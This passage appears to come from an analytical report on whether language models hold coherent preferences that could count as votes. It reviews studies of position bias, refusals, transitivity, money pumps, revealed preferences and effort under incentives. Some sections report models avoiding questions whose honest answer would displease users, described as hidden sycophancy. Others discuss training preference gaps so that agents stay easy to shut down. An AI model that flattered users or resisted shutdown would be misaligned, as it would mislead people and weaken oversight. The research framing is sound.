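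That may also explain why Mazeika and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about GPT-4o. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and put the questions inside long software logs, and the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. But their options ranged from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness, and with options that far apart, the correlation can stay high even if every choice between closely ranked options flips.

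### What newer models do

Position bias has shrunk in models that reason before answering, but it hasn't gone away. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table converts some of their estimates into how often a model would choose the first option if it liked both equally. Model X would choose it 75% of the time.

| Model | Reasoning in the tests | Questions to answer | Work tasks |
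|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 94% | Over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 16% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 28% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | When the model judges it useful | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 41% | 52% |

Only one of the eleven models that could reason before answering, gpt-oss-120b, had a larger position effect than model X on either test. Of the nine models that could not, seven had a larger effect than model X on the work tasks. Sonnet 4.6 favoured whichever question came second but whichever work task came first. A correction estimated from one kind of choice may therefore be wrong for another, so the company has to measure the effect on its own jobs.

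*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position mainly affects choices between options of similar value. This makes clear preferences easier to trust, but it also means that a single *b* for all pairs is a simplification and that the correction is least reliable for close calls, where the company needs it most.

Other format effects persist. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* compared free-text answers with multiple choice on questions about preferences that the given information didn't settle. Format made a significant difference in 10 of 20 comparisons for GPT-5.2 and 11 of 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Personas also still matter. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg et al., 2026), which studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, reported the reversal that occurs when a model adopts an evil character.

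### Allowing "no preference"

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. When they offered four answers that each favoured one country over another, GPT-4o again ranked some countries' lives above others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

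The forced choice may not fully explain the ranking. Developers have good reason to train a model to answer that all lives are equal, so the neutral answer may be a learned formula that hides a leaning. The experiment does show that any leaning is too weak to stop the model from choosing a neutral answer when one is available. This matters for a vote because a ballot that didn't allow ties would have recorded a firm ranking.

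The effect of a neutral option varies widely. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values and let them answer "equal" or "depends". The models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option to tests of social bias rarely changed the balance of the remaining answers by more than five percentage points. Models can also fail to choose such an option when it is the correct answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy* found that, on problems with no valid solution, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" only 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%.

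The Bradley-Terry model can include ties. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a version that gives a tie a weight proportional to the square root of the product of the two strengths. Suppose A has strength 3, B has strength 1, the constant of proportionality is 1 and position has no effect. The weights for A winning, B winning and a tie are then 3, 1 and 1.73, so A wins 52% of the time, B wins 17%, and they tie 30% of the time. An answer of "equal" can be counted as a tie, but "depends" can't, because it may mean that the agent needs to know more about the jobs before it can compare them.

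### Refusals and denials

Some models decline to choose on the grounds that an AI has no preferences. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models what creative writing prompt they would choose purely for their own enjoyment. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of 4,595 conversations. These denials were concentrated in a few models. The Qwen 3.5 models denied having preferences 82 to 95% of the time.

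DeTure argues that developers train models to give false reports about themselves, and compares such a model to an employee whose firm has taught him to deny having opinions about his work. The comparison assumes that the denial is false, but a developer might also train a model to deny having preferences because it has none. If a model would give the same denial either way, the denial is not evidence of whether it has preferences. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) makes this point about denials that training has rewarded. The point applies equally to a model that has learned to name favourites because users find that charming.

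Denials also depend on the question. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations, but its rate of denial was 85% when a later questionnaire asked about the texture of its thinking. A model can consistently claim to prefer a writing prompt and deny having experiences, so the later denials don't necessarily retract the earlier claims, although DeTure treats them as retractions. The study has other weaknesses. A language model labelled the answers, humans checked only a sample, and the paper openly argues for a position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides some independent support for the worry about training, as it found signs that learned denials suppress a model's accurate detection of its own internal states.

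A refusal may be about the prompt's format rather than the options. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) let models leave a conversation, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left, citing a dislike of the prompt's rigid format.

Researchers often drop refusals, but that changes the result. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 times to choose between jobs A and B, and it picks A 30 times, picks B 10 times, and refuses 60 times. Without the refusals, A gets 75% of the votes. If each refusal counts as half a vote for each job, A gets 60%. If the experimenter requires an answer, A could get anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on what the model picks in the 60 cases it had refused.

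In the vote on the three jobs, how the company handles refusals could decide the winner. Suppose all ten instances of X decline to rank the jobs. If the company drops them, ten of the twelve agents have no vote, and C wins the Borda count on the ballots from Y and Z, with 3 points to B's 2 and A's 1. If the company makes the ten instances answer and they write "A over B over C", A wins easily, but those rankings may not reflect preferences the instances actually have.

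Dropping whole models has a similar effect on research. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* excluded models whose training led them to refuse its tests, so its findings apply only to models that would take them. Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers from their rankings of values. For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers and then dropping them raised the correlation between the model's stated values and those it followed in moral dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The higher figure covers only the comparisons in which the model picked a side.

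The best an experimenter can do is record "equal", "depends" and refusals separately and publish results for more than one way of handling them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reported results with and without indirect refusals, which came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4, and its main effects held in both cases.

It also helps to ask the agent to choose without asking it to claim that it prefers anything. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues told the model to "pick one task to complete". If an agent denies having preferences but picks job A over job B 95 times out of 100, whatever the order, the wording and the names of the jobs, its denial is a poor guide to its behaviour, and it has at least a quasi-preference for A over B.

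## Whether the answers form one ranking

A ballot that ranks A over B over C contains three comparisons, because it also puts A over C. Suppose researchers ask model X about each pair of jobs many times, correct for the order in which the jobs are presented, and find that X picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60%. The majority answers give the order A, B, C, but it is odd that X picks A less often over C, the job ranked last, than over B.

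### Testing for completeness

Forced choices can't show that an ordering is complete, because the agent has to name a job even when it has no view. Some studies report a figure for completeness, but that figure measures something else.

Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by decisiveness, the average confidence with which a model picks one outcome over another, and found that larger models were more decisive. But an agent that considers two options exactly equal has a complete ordering of them, and it would score low because it should pick each about half the time. Decisiveness would also be high for an agent that always picks the longer description, even if it had no view of the outcomes.

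*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters. Ten of the twelve models scored above 0.96, while Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. This is a useful check on the answer format, but a model can answer "A" every time without comparing the options. The small-improvement test is still the best test of completeness.

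### Weak and strong transitivity

Transitivity is easier to test. A model's answers vary, so researchers use versions of transitivity that apply to how often it picks each option. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if the agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. Model X passes with 60%.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last rate to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. X fails because it picks A over C only 60% of the time, and it would have to do so at least 75% of the time.

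The strong condition follows if each job has a fixed score and the agent's choices depend only on the difference between scores. A's lead over C is then its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so it can't be smaller than either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B (3 to 1) multiplied by the odds of B over C (7 to 3). That gives 7 to 1, or 87.5%, well above 60%.

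An agent can fail the strong test and still have sensible preferences. Suppose it can't decide between jobs A and C and picks each half the time. Now make A five minutes shorter and call the result A+. The agent picks A+ over A 99% of the time, because A+ is the same job done faster. But saving five minutes hardly affects its choice between A and C, so it picks A+ over C perhaps 51% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 99%. The failure shows that no single score per job explains how often the agent picks each one, but the agent may still have an ordering.

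Checking for cycles can also give different results for single answers than for majorities. If X answers each of the three questions once, and independently, its answers form a cycle 25.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.70 × 0.40 in one direction plus 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 in the other). Three fair coin tosses would form a cycle 25% of the time. So a researcher who asks each question only once could conclude that X answers at random, although its majorities form a ranking.

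### What a good fit to a utility model shows

If the researchers asked about each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry utilities for X would predict 64% for A over B, 59% for B over C and 71% for A over C. Each prediction is off by 11 percentage points, but all three identify the correct favourite. This poor fit is therefore 100% accurate if accuracy means the proportion of favourites predicted correctly.

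The best-known case for coherent preferences in AI agents comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who gave 23 language models forced choices between pairs of outcomes from a widely varied set of 500. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility and a variance. It assumes that, for each choice, each outcome's utility is drawn at random from a bell curve with that average and variance, and the agent picks the outcome with the higher utility.

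The fitted utilities predicted choices between new pairs of options more accurately for language models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preference cycles were also rarer in these models, and their probability fell below 1% in the largest models. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Probes could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

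Random answers would not produce this pattern, so the claim that coherence grows with scale is well supported for these outcomes. It is less clear whether the claim holds for three similar jobs, since many pairs from such a varied list should be easy to choose between. The accuracy measure counts only favourites, so it would also miss errors like the ones in X's fit.

The Thurstonian model is less strict than Bradley-Terry. Its variances can differ, so A can beat C less often than A beats B. But the rate for A over C can't fall below the smaller of the other two rates, which is 70% here, so X's 60% would contradict this model too.

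Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. A good fit alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show that the fitted numbers are preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* includes a task in which models say which of two US cities has more people. One scale was enough to describe the answers of Gemma 4 31B, but those answers are judgements about population and don't show that the model prefers New York to Denver.

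Developers can also deliberately train a model to rank options in a particular way. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training Llama 3.1 8B towards two different levels of risk aversion. The model's choices then closely matched each target. Such a model may do well on coherence tests, but its answers reflect the ranking its principal wanted.

### Several rankings in one agent

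X's answers look less strange if it draws a ranking at random each time it chooses, then follows that ranking. Both mixtures of rankings below reproduce its choice rates exactly.

| Ranking | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 60% | 45% |
| A over C over B | 0% | 15% |
| B over C over A | 10% | 25% |
| C over A over B | 15% | 15% |
| C over B over A | 15% | 0% |

In the first mixture, for example, A is above B in the rankings that start with A (60%) and in "C over A over B" (15%), a total of 75%. X answers like an electorate of 100 people in which 60 share one ranking and the other 40 are split among three others. Each of these imaginary voters has a ranking, but no single scale fits their combined answers.

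The two mixtures also show that pairwise rates don't determine how often X puts each job first. A is the first choice in 60% of draws in both mixtures. In the first mixture, C is the first choice in 30% of draws and B in 10%, but in the second, B is first in 25% and C in 15%. Researchers who only ask about pairs therefore can't tell whether X puts B or C first more often.

These mixtures also fit poorly with the ten identical ballots, since independent draws from the first mixture would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. Either a low sampling temperature hid the variation, or asking for a full ranking produces different answers from asking about pairs.

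For a mixture of rankings to match X's rates, 75% of the draws must put A over B and 70% must put B over C, so at least 45% must do both (75 + 70 − 100). Those draws also put A over C, because every ranking is transitive. A rate below 45% for A over C would therefore not fit any mixture, but X's rate is 60%.

### Evidence for mixtures

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

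The researchers then calculated how often strong transitivity would fail by chance if each item had one score with independent noise. The real failures were larger, even within a single wording and order of presentation. The excess varied widely. In the car dilemmas, rates typically fell short by about 3 percentage points more than chance would explain for Gemma 4 31B, and about 9 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B comparing cities, the excess was only 0.02 points.

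The researchers describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". To explain the failures, they fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley-Terry scales, with an allowance for random answers. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single scale did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

Applying the same method to people's answers to the car dilemmas produced three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives. But the data came from a crowd, so these rankings could belong to different people. The rankings found in a language model's answers need not reflect points of view. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third, while its main one placed it 41st. The difference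 comes from conflicting information about Denver rather than a disagreement about values.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for mixtures. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The models read pairs of short scenes and chose the morally worse one. In one scene a boy throws rocks at grazing cows, and in another a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product.

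Each scene violates one of seven moral principles, such as physical care, loyalty or fairness, so there are 21 pairs of principles to compare. Wasson and colleagues ran these 21 comparisons on five models, at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of answers. They read each model's probabilities directly from its first token.

| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 | GPT-5.2's sets, out of 12 |
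|---|---|---|
| One order, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 | 10 |
| One order, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 | 6 |
| Some mixture of orders | 13 | 5 |

Thirty-six out of 60 is well above chance. If a coin decided each of the 21 comparisons, the answers would fit a single order only 0.24% of the time. But a model that always picks the first scene will also appear to have a perfect ranking if the pairs list the principles in a fixed order, and reversing the pairs will reverse that ranking. Something close to this happened to Grok at the fourth level of severity, where reversing the pairs moved physical care from the top of the ranking to second from the bottom. Across all the models, reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases.

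### Why the two studies disagree

One study's results favour mixtures over a single scale, while the other finds single orders far more often than mixtures. They conflict partly because they define a fit differently. For Wasson and colleagues, answers fit one order if the majority choices are consistent with it, as X's are. A single Bradley-Terry scale must also match the choice rates, and X's rates don't fit one. So X would count as having one order in Wasson and colleagues' study and as needing several in the other. "Random utility" also means one score with independent noise in one paper and a mixture of orders in the other, which adds to the confusion.

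Their tests for mixtures differ too. Wasson and colleagues require the probabilities to match some mixture almost exactly. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time each, every mixture that matches those figures picks A over C at least 98% of the time, so a model that does so only 97% of the time fails. Comparing predictions is more lenient, since a mixture that is off by one percentage point can still beat a single scale that is off by ten.

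The most important difference is probably that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fitted its mixtures to answers pooled across four wordings and both orders of presentation. Suppose an agent always ranks A over B over C under one wording and C over B over A under another. A mixture of the two rankings would fit the pooled answers perfectly, even though the agent's ranking never varies within a wording.

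Wasson and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. None of Gemini's 12 sets fitted a mixture, but the average of the 12 did. When they averaged each model's sets, four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture, with physical care first and loyalty last. Averaging can create a fit to a mixture and can never destroy one, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. It can, however, destroy a single order. They give the example of two sets with these rates:

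- In one, the model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 90%, which gives the order A, B, C.
- In the other, the rates are 20%, 90% and 0%, which gives the order B, C, A.

The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so the majorities form a cycle, although neither set did.

The failures of strong transitivity also occurred within a single wording and order, so pooling doesn't explain them. There is good evidence that one scale is not enough for these models, but weaker evidence that a mixture of rankings is the reason. Gemma 4 31B clearly failed strong transitivity on the car dilemmas, yet the method found only one component in its answers, so a mixture doesn't explain that failure. Another possible explanation is that the agent compares different pairs on different criteria, such as A and B on usefulness but A and C on speed.

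A more direct test would be to copy a conversation just after the agent has read about the jobs, then ask each copy about one pair. If the agent settles on a ranking while reading, the copies' answers should fit a single ranking, though that ranking may differ between conversations. If it draws a new ranking for each answer, the answers will often contradict each other.

### Order and strength

An agent can have a stable order of preference without a stable strength of preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested this by having models choose between portfolios described by their expected return and a measure of risk. The models never favoured a portfolio with a lower return and more risk. Their answers about three portfolios were transitive between 95.7% and 100% of the time according to the paper's text, although the detailed results list Claude 4.5 Haiku at 85.7%.

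The models' choices were highly consistent, but the task makes consistency easy. A model that subtracts a fixed penalty for risk from the expected return will never produce a cycle, and a simple formula of this kind described most of the models' choices well. Consistency may be harder when choosing between jobs, because two numbers rarely capture everything relevant about a job.

The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when somebody adds a third option that is clearly worse than both. The study's index is 1 if the odds don't change and 2/(1 + *k*) if they change by a factor of *k*. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average, 0.920 (a factor of about 1.2), and Gemma 4 31B had the lowest, 0.122 (a factor of about 15). A change that large would turn X's 75% chance of choosing A over B into either 98%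 or 16%.

The order of the portfolios mostly stayed the same, since a change in the strength of a preference reverses a choice only when the two options are close. But an agent's choices between pairs of jobs may not predict how it ranks three jobs on one ballot.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) measured the strength of preferences in dollars. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read a description of what somebody wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, then estimated the most that person would pay for each option. In separate conversations, they estimated how much the price of one option would have to change to make it just as attractive as another.

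The two kinds of estimate should agree. If a person would pay $300 for one flight and $260 for another, then at equal prices the first is $40 better. But the estimates differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. No model's answers fitted a single set of values across all nine groups of questions. For the hotels, even the best-fitting values were typically off by 19% to 45% of the price.

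The two methods clearly favoured different offers in only 2% to 13% of comparisons, so the order was again much more stable than the amounts. Because the models were judging another person's preferences, the study provides little evidence about whether they have consistent preferences of their own. It is more relevant to delegates, because an agent that divides ten points among projects on its owner's behalf could rank them correctly and still get the amounts badly wrong.

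### Money pumps

The standard argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump, and its classic source is a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Suppose an agent has job C and prefers job A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader offers to swap C for B if the agent also pays one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers B. It then pays a cent to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. It now has C again and has lost three cents, which would be the company's money if the agent managed a company's budget. The trader can then repeat the same offers.

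Random variation can have the same effect without any cycle in the majorities. If X makes a fresh draw at every step and ignores the tiny fee, it swaps C for B with probability 70%, B for A with 75% and A for C with 40%. It therefore goes all the way round 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an agent that tosses a coin at each step. But if X draws one ranking and keeps it for the whole conversation, it can never go all the way round, because no ranking contains a cycle.

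Critics of the argument point out that an agent with cyclic preferences can refuse the first trade if it foresees that the three trades lead back to C at a loss. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has replied with pumps designed to work even on agents that plan ahead. An agent could also remember what it has given up and refuse to buy it back. Others, such as the economist Paul Anand, deny that rationality requires transitivity.

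The dispute is about whether cyclic preferences are wise. The agent in the example loses money because it prefers each job to the one it gives up. A cycle is therefore a reason not to treat its ballot as a single ranking, but it doesn't show that the agent has no preferences.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Incomplete preferences allow a similar pump. Suppose an agent has no view on how job A compares with B. Let A− be job A made an hour longer, and suppose the agent has no view on how A− compares with B either. The agent has A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent has no objection, so it may accept. The trader then offers A− for B, and again the agent may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A−, which it likes less than the A it started with.

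The agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Since it gave up A, it would refuse A−. This works for an agent that remembers its trades, but a trader who deals with a different instance of X each time could still cause the loss unless the company keeps a record.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes deliberately training gaps like these into agents to keep them easy to shut down. An agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. It would then work well for as long as it runs, but have no reason to use resources to run longer.

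Indifference would not be enough, because even a small bonus for a late shutdown would make the agent favour it. Thornley and colleagues have tried the approach on simple agents that move around a grid. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while collecting as much as it can within each run.

However, the gaps in an agent's preferences may not last. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can often do better by committing in advance to certain trades, and that these commitments gradually make it behave as if its preferences were complete. Results from a grid are also weak evidence of whether the training would work on a language model that runs a company's jobs.

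If this training worked, the agent would appear to fail the usual tests. Given a choice between a shorter and a longer run, it would sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, and small improvements to either would barely change how often it picked each, so it would violate strong transitivity. A forced ranking would record a preference that its developers had trained it not to have.

### The human standard

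People fail some of these tests too. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices in 1969, as Ford and colleagues note. Later work found that violations occur mostly among options of nearly equal value, and that serious ones are rare once researchers allow for random variation. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that people's moral judgements are transitive under suitable statistical models, and so are the mate choices of fruit flies and convict cichlids, a kind of fish.

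Order and wording also affect people's moral judgements, and researchers haven't settled whether the effects are larger in language models. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people any of their questions, so their results can't show that the models are less consistent than the people whose wishes they estimate.

Elections don't require voters to have transitive preferences, so it would be unfair to demand perfect coherence only from machines. But we have plenty of other evidence that people have preferences, including what they do when they don't get their way. An AI agent's answers are often most of the evidence we have, so if they are inconsistent, we have much less reason to believe that the agent has an underlying ranking. Consistent answers, in turn, are only weak evidence that an agent is a plausible voter, since the fruit flies also chose consistently.

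## Whether the preference lasts and guides action

Suppose a model always ranks A over B over C, whatever the order of the list, and its answers fit a single scale. It may still have only a habit of giving that answer when asked, like a man who tells every pollster that he prefers opera to football but never goes to the opera.

Economists distinguish stated from revealed preferences. A stated preference is what someone says they would choose when nothing follows from the answer, while a revealed preference is inferred from choices they have to live with or carry out. The twelve agents' ballots fall between the two, because the agents will have to do the winning job, but A wins by so much that no single ballot affects the result.

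The company could check in three ways whether model X's ranking is more than a habit.

| Check | How to run it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on the ranking | Let an instance pick a job and start work on it | It ranks A first but picks B when it has to do the work |
| It gives something up for its favourite | Attach a cost to A and raise it step by step | It drops A at the slightest cost, or its choices have no steady relation to the cost |
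| The ranking survives changes | Ask again in a new conversation, with another character, and after further training | The order changes although nothing relevant to the jobs has |

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers and required each model to perform the tasks it chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter version of a task and one with twice as many items. Half of the task types were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors.

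The models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. A model that merely dislikes long answers would pick it equally often for both kinds of task, as long as the answers were equally long. The gap between the two kinds of task tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that didn't reason, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

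Wang and colleagues call this an aversion to tedium, but it could also be an aversion to mistakes. Sorting 160 words gives a model 160 chances to get something wrong, while a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A dull task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help distinguish the two explanations.

In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues had first let the models write about anything they liked, and 84% of the resulting 400 essays were contemplative, with memory and attention the most common subjects. They then used a language model to write 20 questions that would draw out similar texts, called these "leisure" questions, and mixed them with 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best. Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next, while ethical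 judgments and product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models. A question from the top category would typically be chosen over one from the bottom category 97% of the time.

The models show the same taste in their free writing and their forced choices, which is good evidence of a stable disposition. The strength of that taste is harder to judge. A language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, so the models' preference for well-written questions may explain part of the gap.

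The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. By the study's estimates, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues see this as a hidden form of sycophancy. A helpful assistant is unlikely to state this preference, so a test of revealed preferences can detect what asking the model would probably miss.

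The third experiment is the closest to the vote on jobs A, B and C. The models chose between pieces of professional work from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations, and began the one they chose. They liked professional, scientific and technical work best and disliked real estate, retail and finance. The software stopped them after 300 tokens to save money. The models didn't know it would, so they had reason to choose as if they had to finish. But the experiment can't show whether they would have stuck with the job.

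The models largely agreed with one another about questions. The median rank correlation between two models was about 0.79. For occupational tasks it was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models had almost unrelated or even slightly opposed tastes. (Agreement like this affects how much each extra ballot adds to a vote.)

More capable models also had fewer preference cycles. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67, and it weakened only slightly, to −0.60, when Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias. For the work tasks, excluding those models left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance. This weaker result is the relevant one for a vote on jobs, because a company can cancel position bias by showing every pair in both orders but can't remove a real cycle that way. Wang and colleagues prefer the results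 for all the models because a model with cyclic preferences is incoherent whatever the cause, which is fair as a description of the model.

Wang and colleagues compare their method to economics experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. This comparison holds only if it matters to the model which task it does. A person who picks the dull task loses an evening, but it's unclear what an instance loses by sorting words. The results are strong evidence that the models have preferences in the sense of patterns of choice, and that they have quasi-desires. They also give interpretationists some support, because the same tastes predict behaviour in more than one setting. They don't support a hedonic theory of preference, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything.

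### Working harder for a preferred outcome

People usually put more effort into getting things they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a thousand people from one country or another, or enacting one of two policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted other choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, so the preferences were highly coherent on the usual measure.

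The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which of the two entries was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

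Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the incentive had no detectable effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. A larger gap in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

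The models could have done better, and the judges were able to notice when they did. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to make an effort, the new entries won 76.8% of comparisons, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these methods of measuring utility don't find desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. Their controls make this conclusion hard to dismiss, but the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. Someone who wants to save a thousand lives has no reason to polish an essay for a prize she thinks is fictional. Interpretationists attribute desires together with beliefs, so they would want a version of the experiment in which the money is real and the model has good reason to believe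 it.

Another result in the paper complicates both readings. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the models wrote worse entries, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no stated cause. The models evidently took the sponsor's promise into account. They may have been trying to prevent harm, which would be a preference that guides action. Or harmful words may trigger a trained reluctance, whether or not the models believe their entries will have any consequences.

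There is some evidence that models' preferences carry over to behaviour other than effort. Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

The results of Zhou and Ackerman are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. In the choice experiments, a model gets the task it prefers just by naming it. In the competition, it has to work out that better writing makes the preferred outcome more likely, and then write better for that reason. A vote on jobs is more like the choice experiments. So X may reliably pick job A, but the company shouldn't assume that X will do the job better because it voted for it.

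A more direct test would use the jobs as incentives. The company could promise one instance job A, and another instance job C, as a reward for good work on an unrelated task, and keep both promises. If X wants A in the interpretationist or functionalist sense, the first instance should on average do better work. A theory that identifies preferences with patterns of choice doesn't predict this difference, so equally good work from the two instances wouldn't be evidence against it.

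*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in games about money and the environment. The paper fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict the last round of each game, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. The size of the errors for the partner's money and for the environment varied by game and model.

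### Can an agent describe its own priorities?

The company might ask X what it cares about instead of watching what it does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' descriptions of what they care about, using medical cases. GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout read about a patient and chose whether to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate conversations, the models estimated the probability that the patient had the illness.

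The researchers then looked for the penalties that would best explain the decisions. In an invented example, a model estimates a 30% chance of illness and assigns a penalty of 5 to a missed illness, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a deferral. The expected penalty is 1.5 for ruling out the illness (30% of 5), 0.7 for diagnosing it (70% of 1) and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for deferring were 0.8, it should diagnose the illness. With enough decisions, researchers can work backwards to the ratios between the penalties.

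Costs inferred in this way matched between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs that the models reported matched between 24% and 60%. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, since the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which made their decisions easy to match. For Llama, the inferred costs did barely better than its best self-report (61.3% against 60.4%). For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap was over 50 percentage points, so at least that model's reported costs predict its decisions poorly.

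The inferred costs weren't stable either. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability of illness to the prompt, even one the model had estimated earlier, the model acted as if deferring had become more costly. Its decisions then fitted the inferred costs better, with matches of 85% to 100%, but the costs were different. A model can therefore pursue a coherent goal within one prompt and a different goal in the next. Telling the models to use particular costs usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and sometimes moved them in the wrong direction.

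These costs concern patients, so we can learn little from them about what a model prefers for itself. But they give the company more reason to doubt the explanations that agents write for their ballots.

### Paying for a preference

Animal researchers measure how strongly an animal wants something by making it harder to get. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* applies this idea to three Claude models from 2025. Each model first said what it would most like to talk about, then explored a virtual building with four rooms of letters to answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite subjects, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of it.

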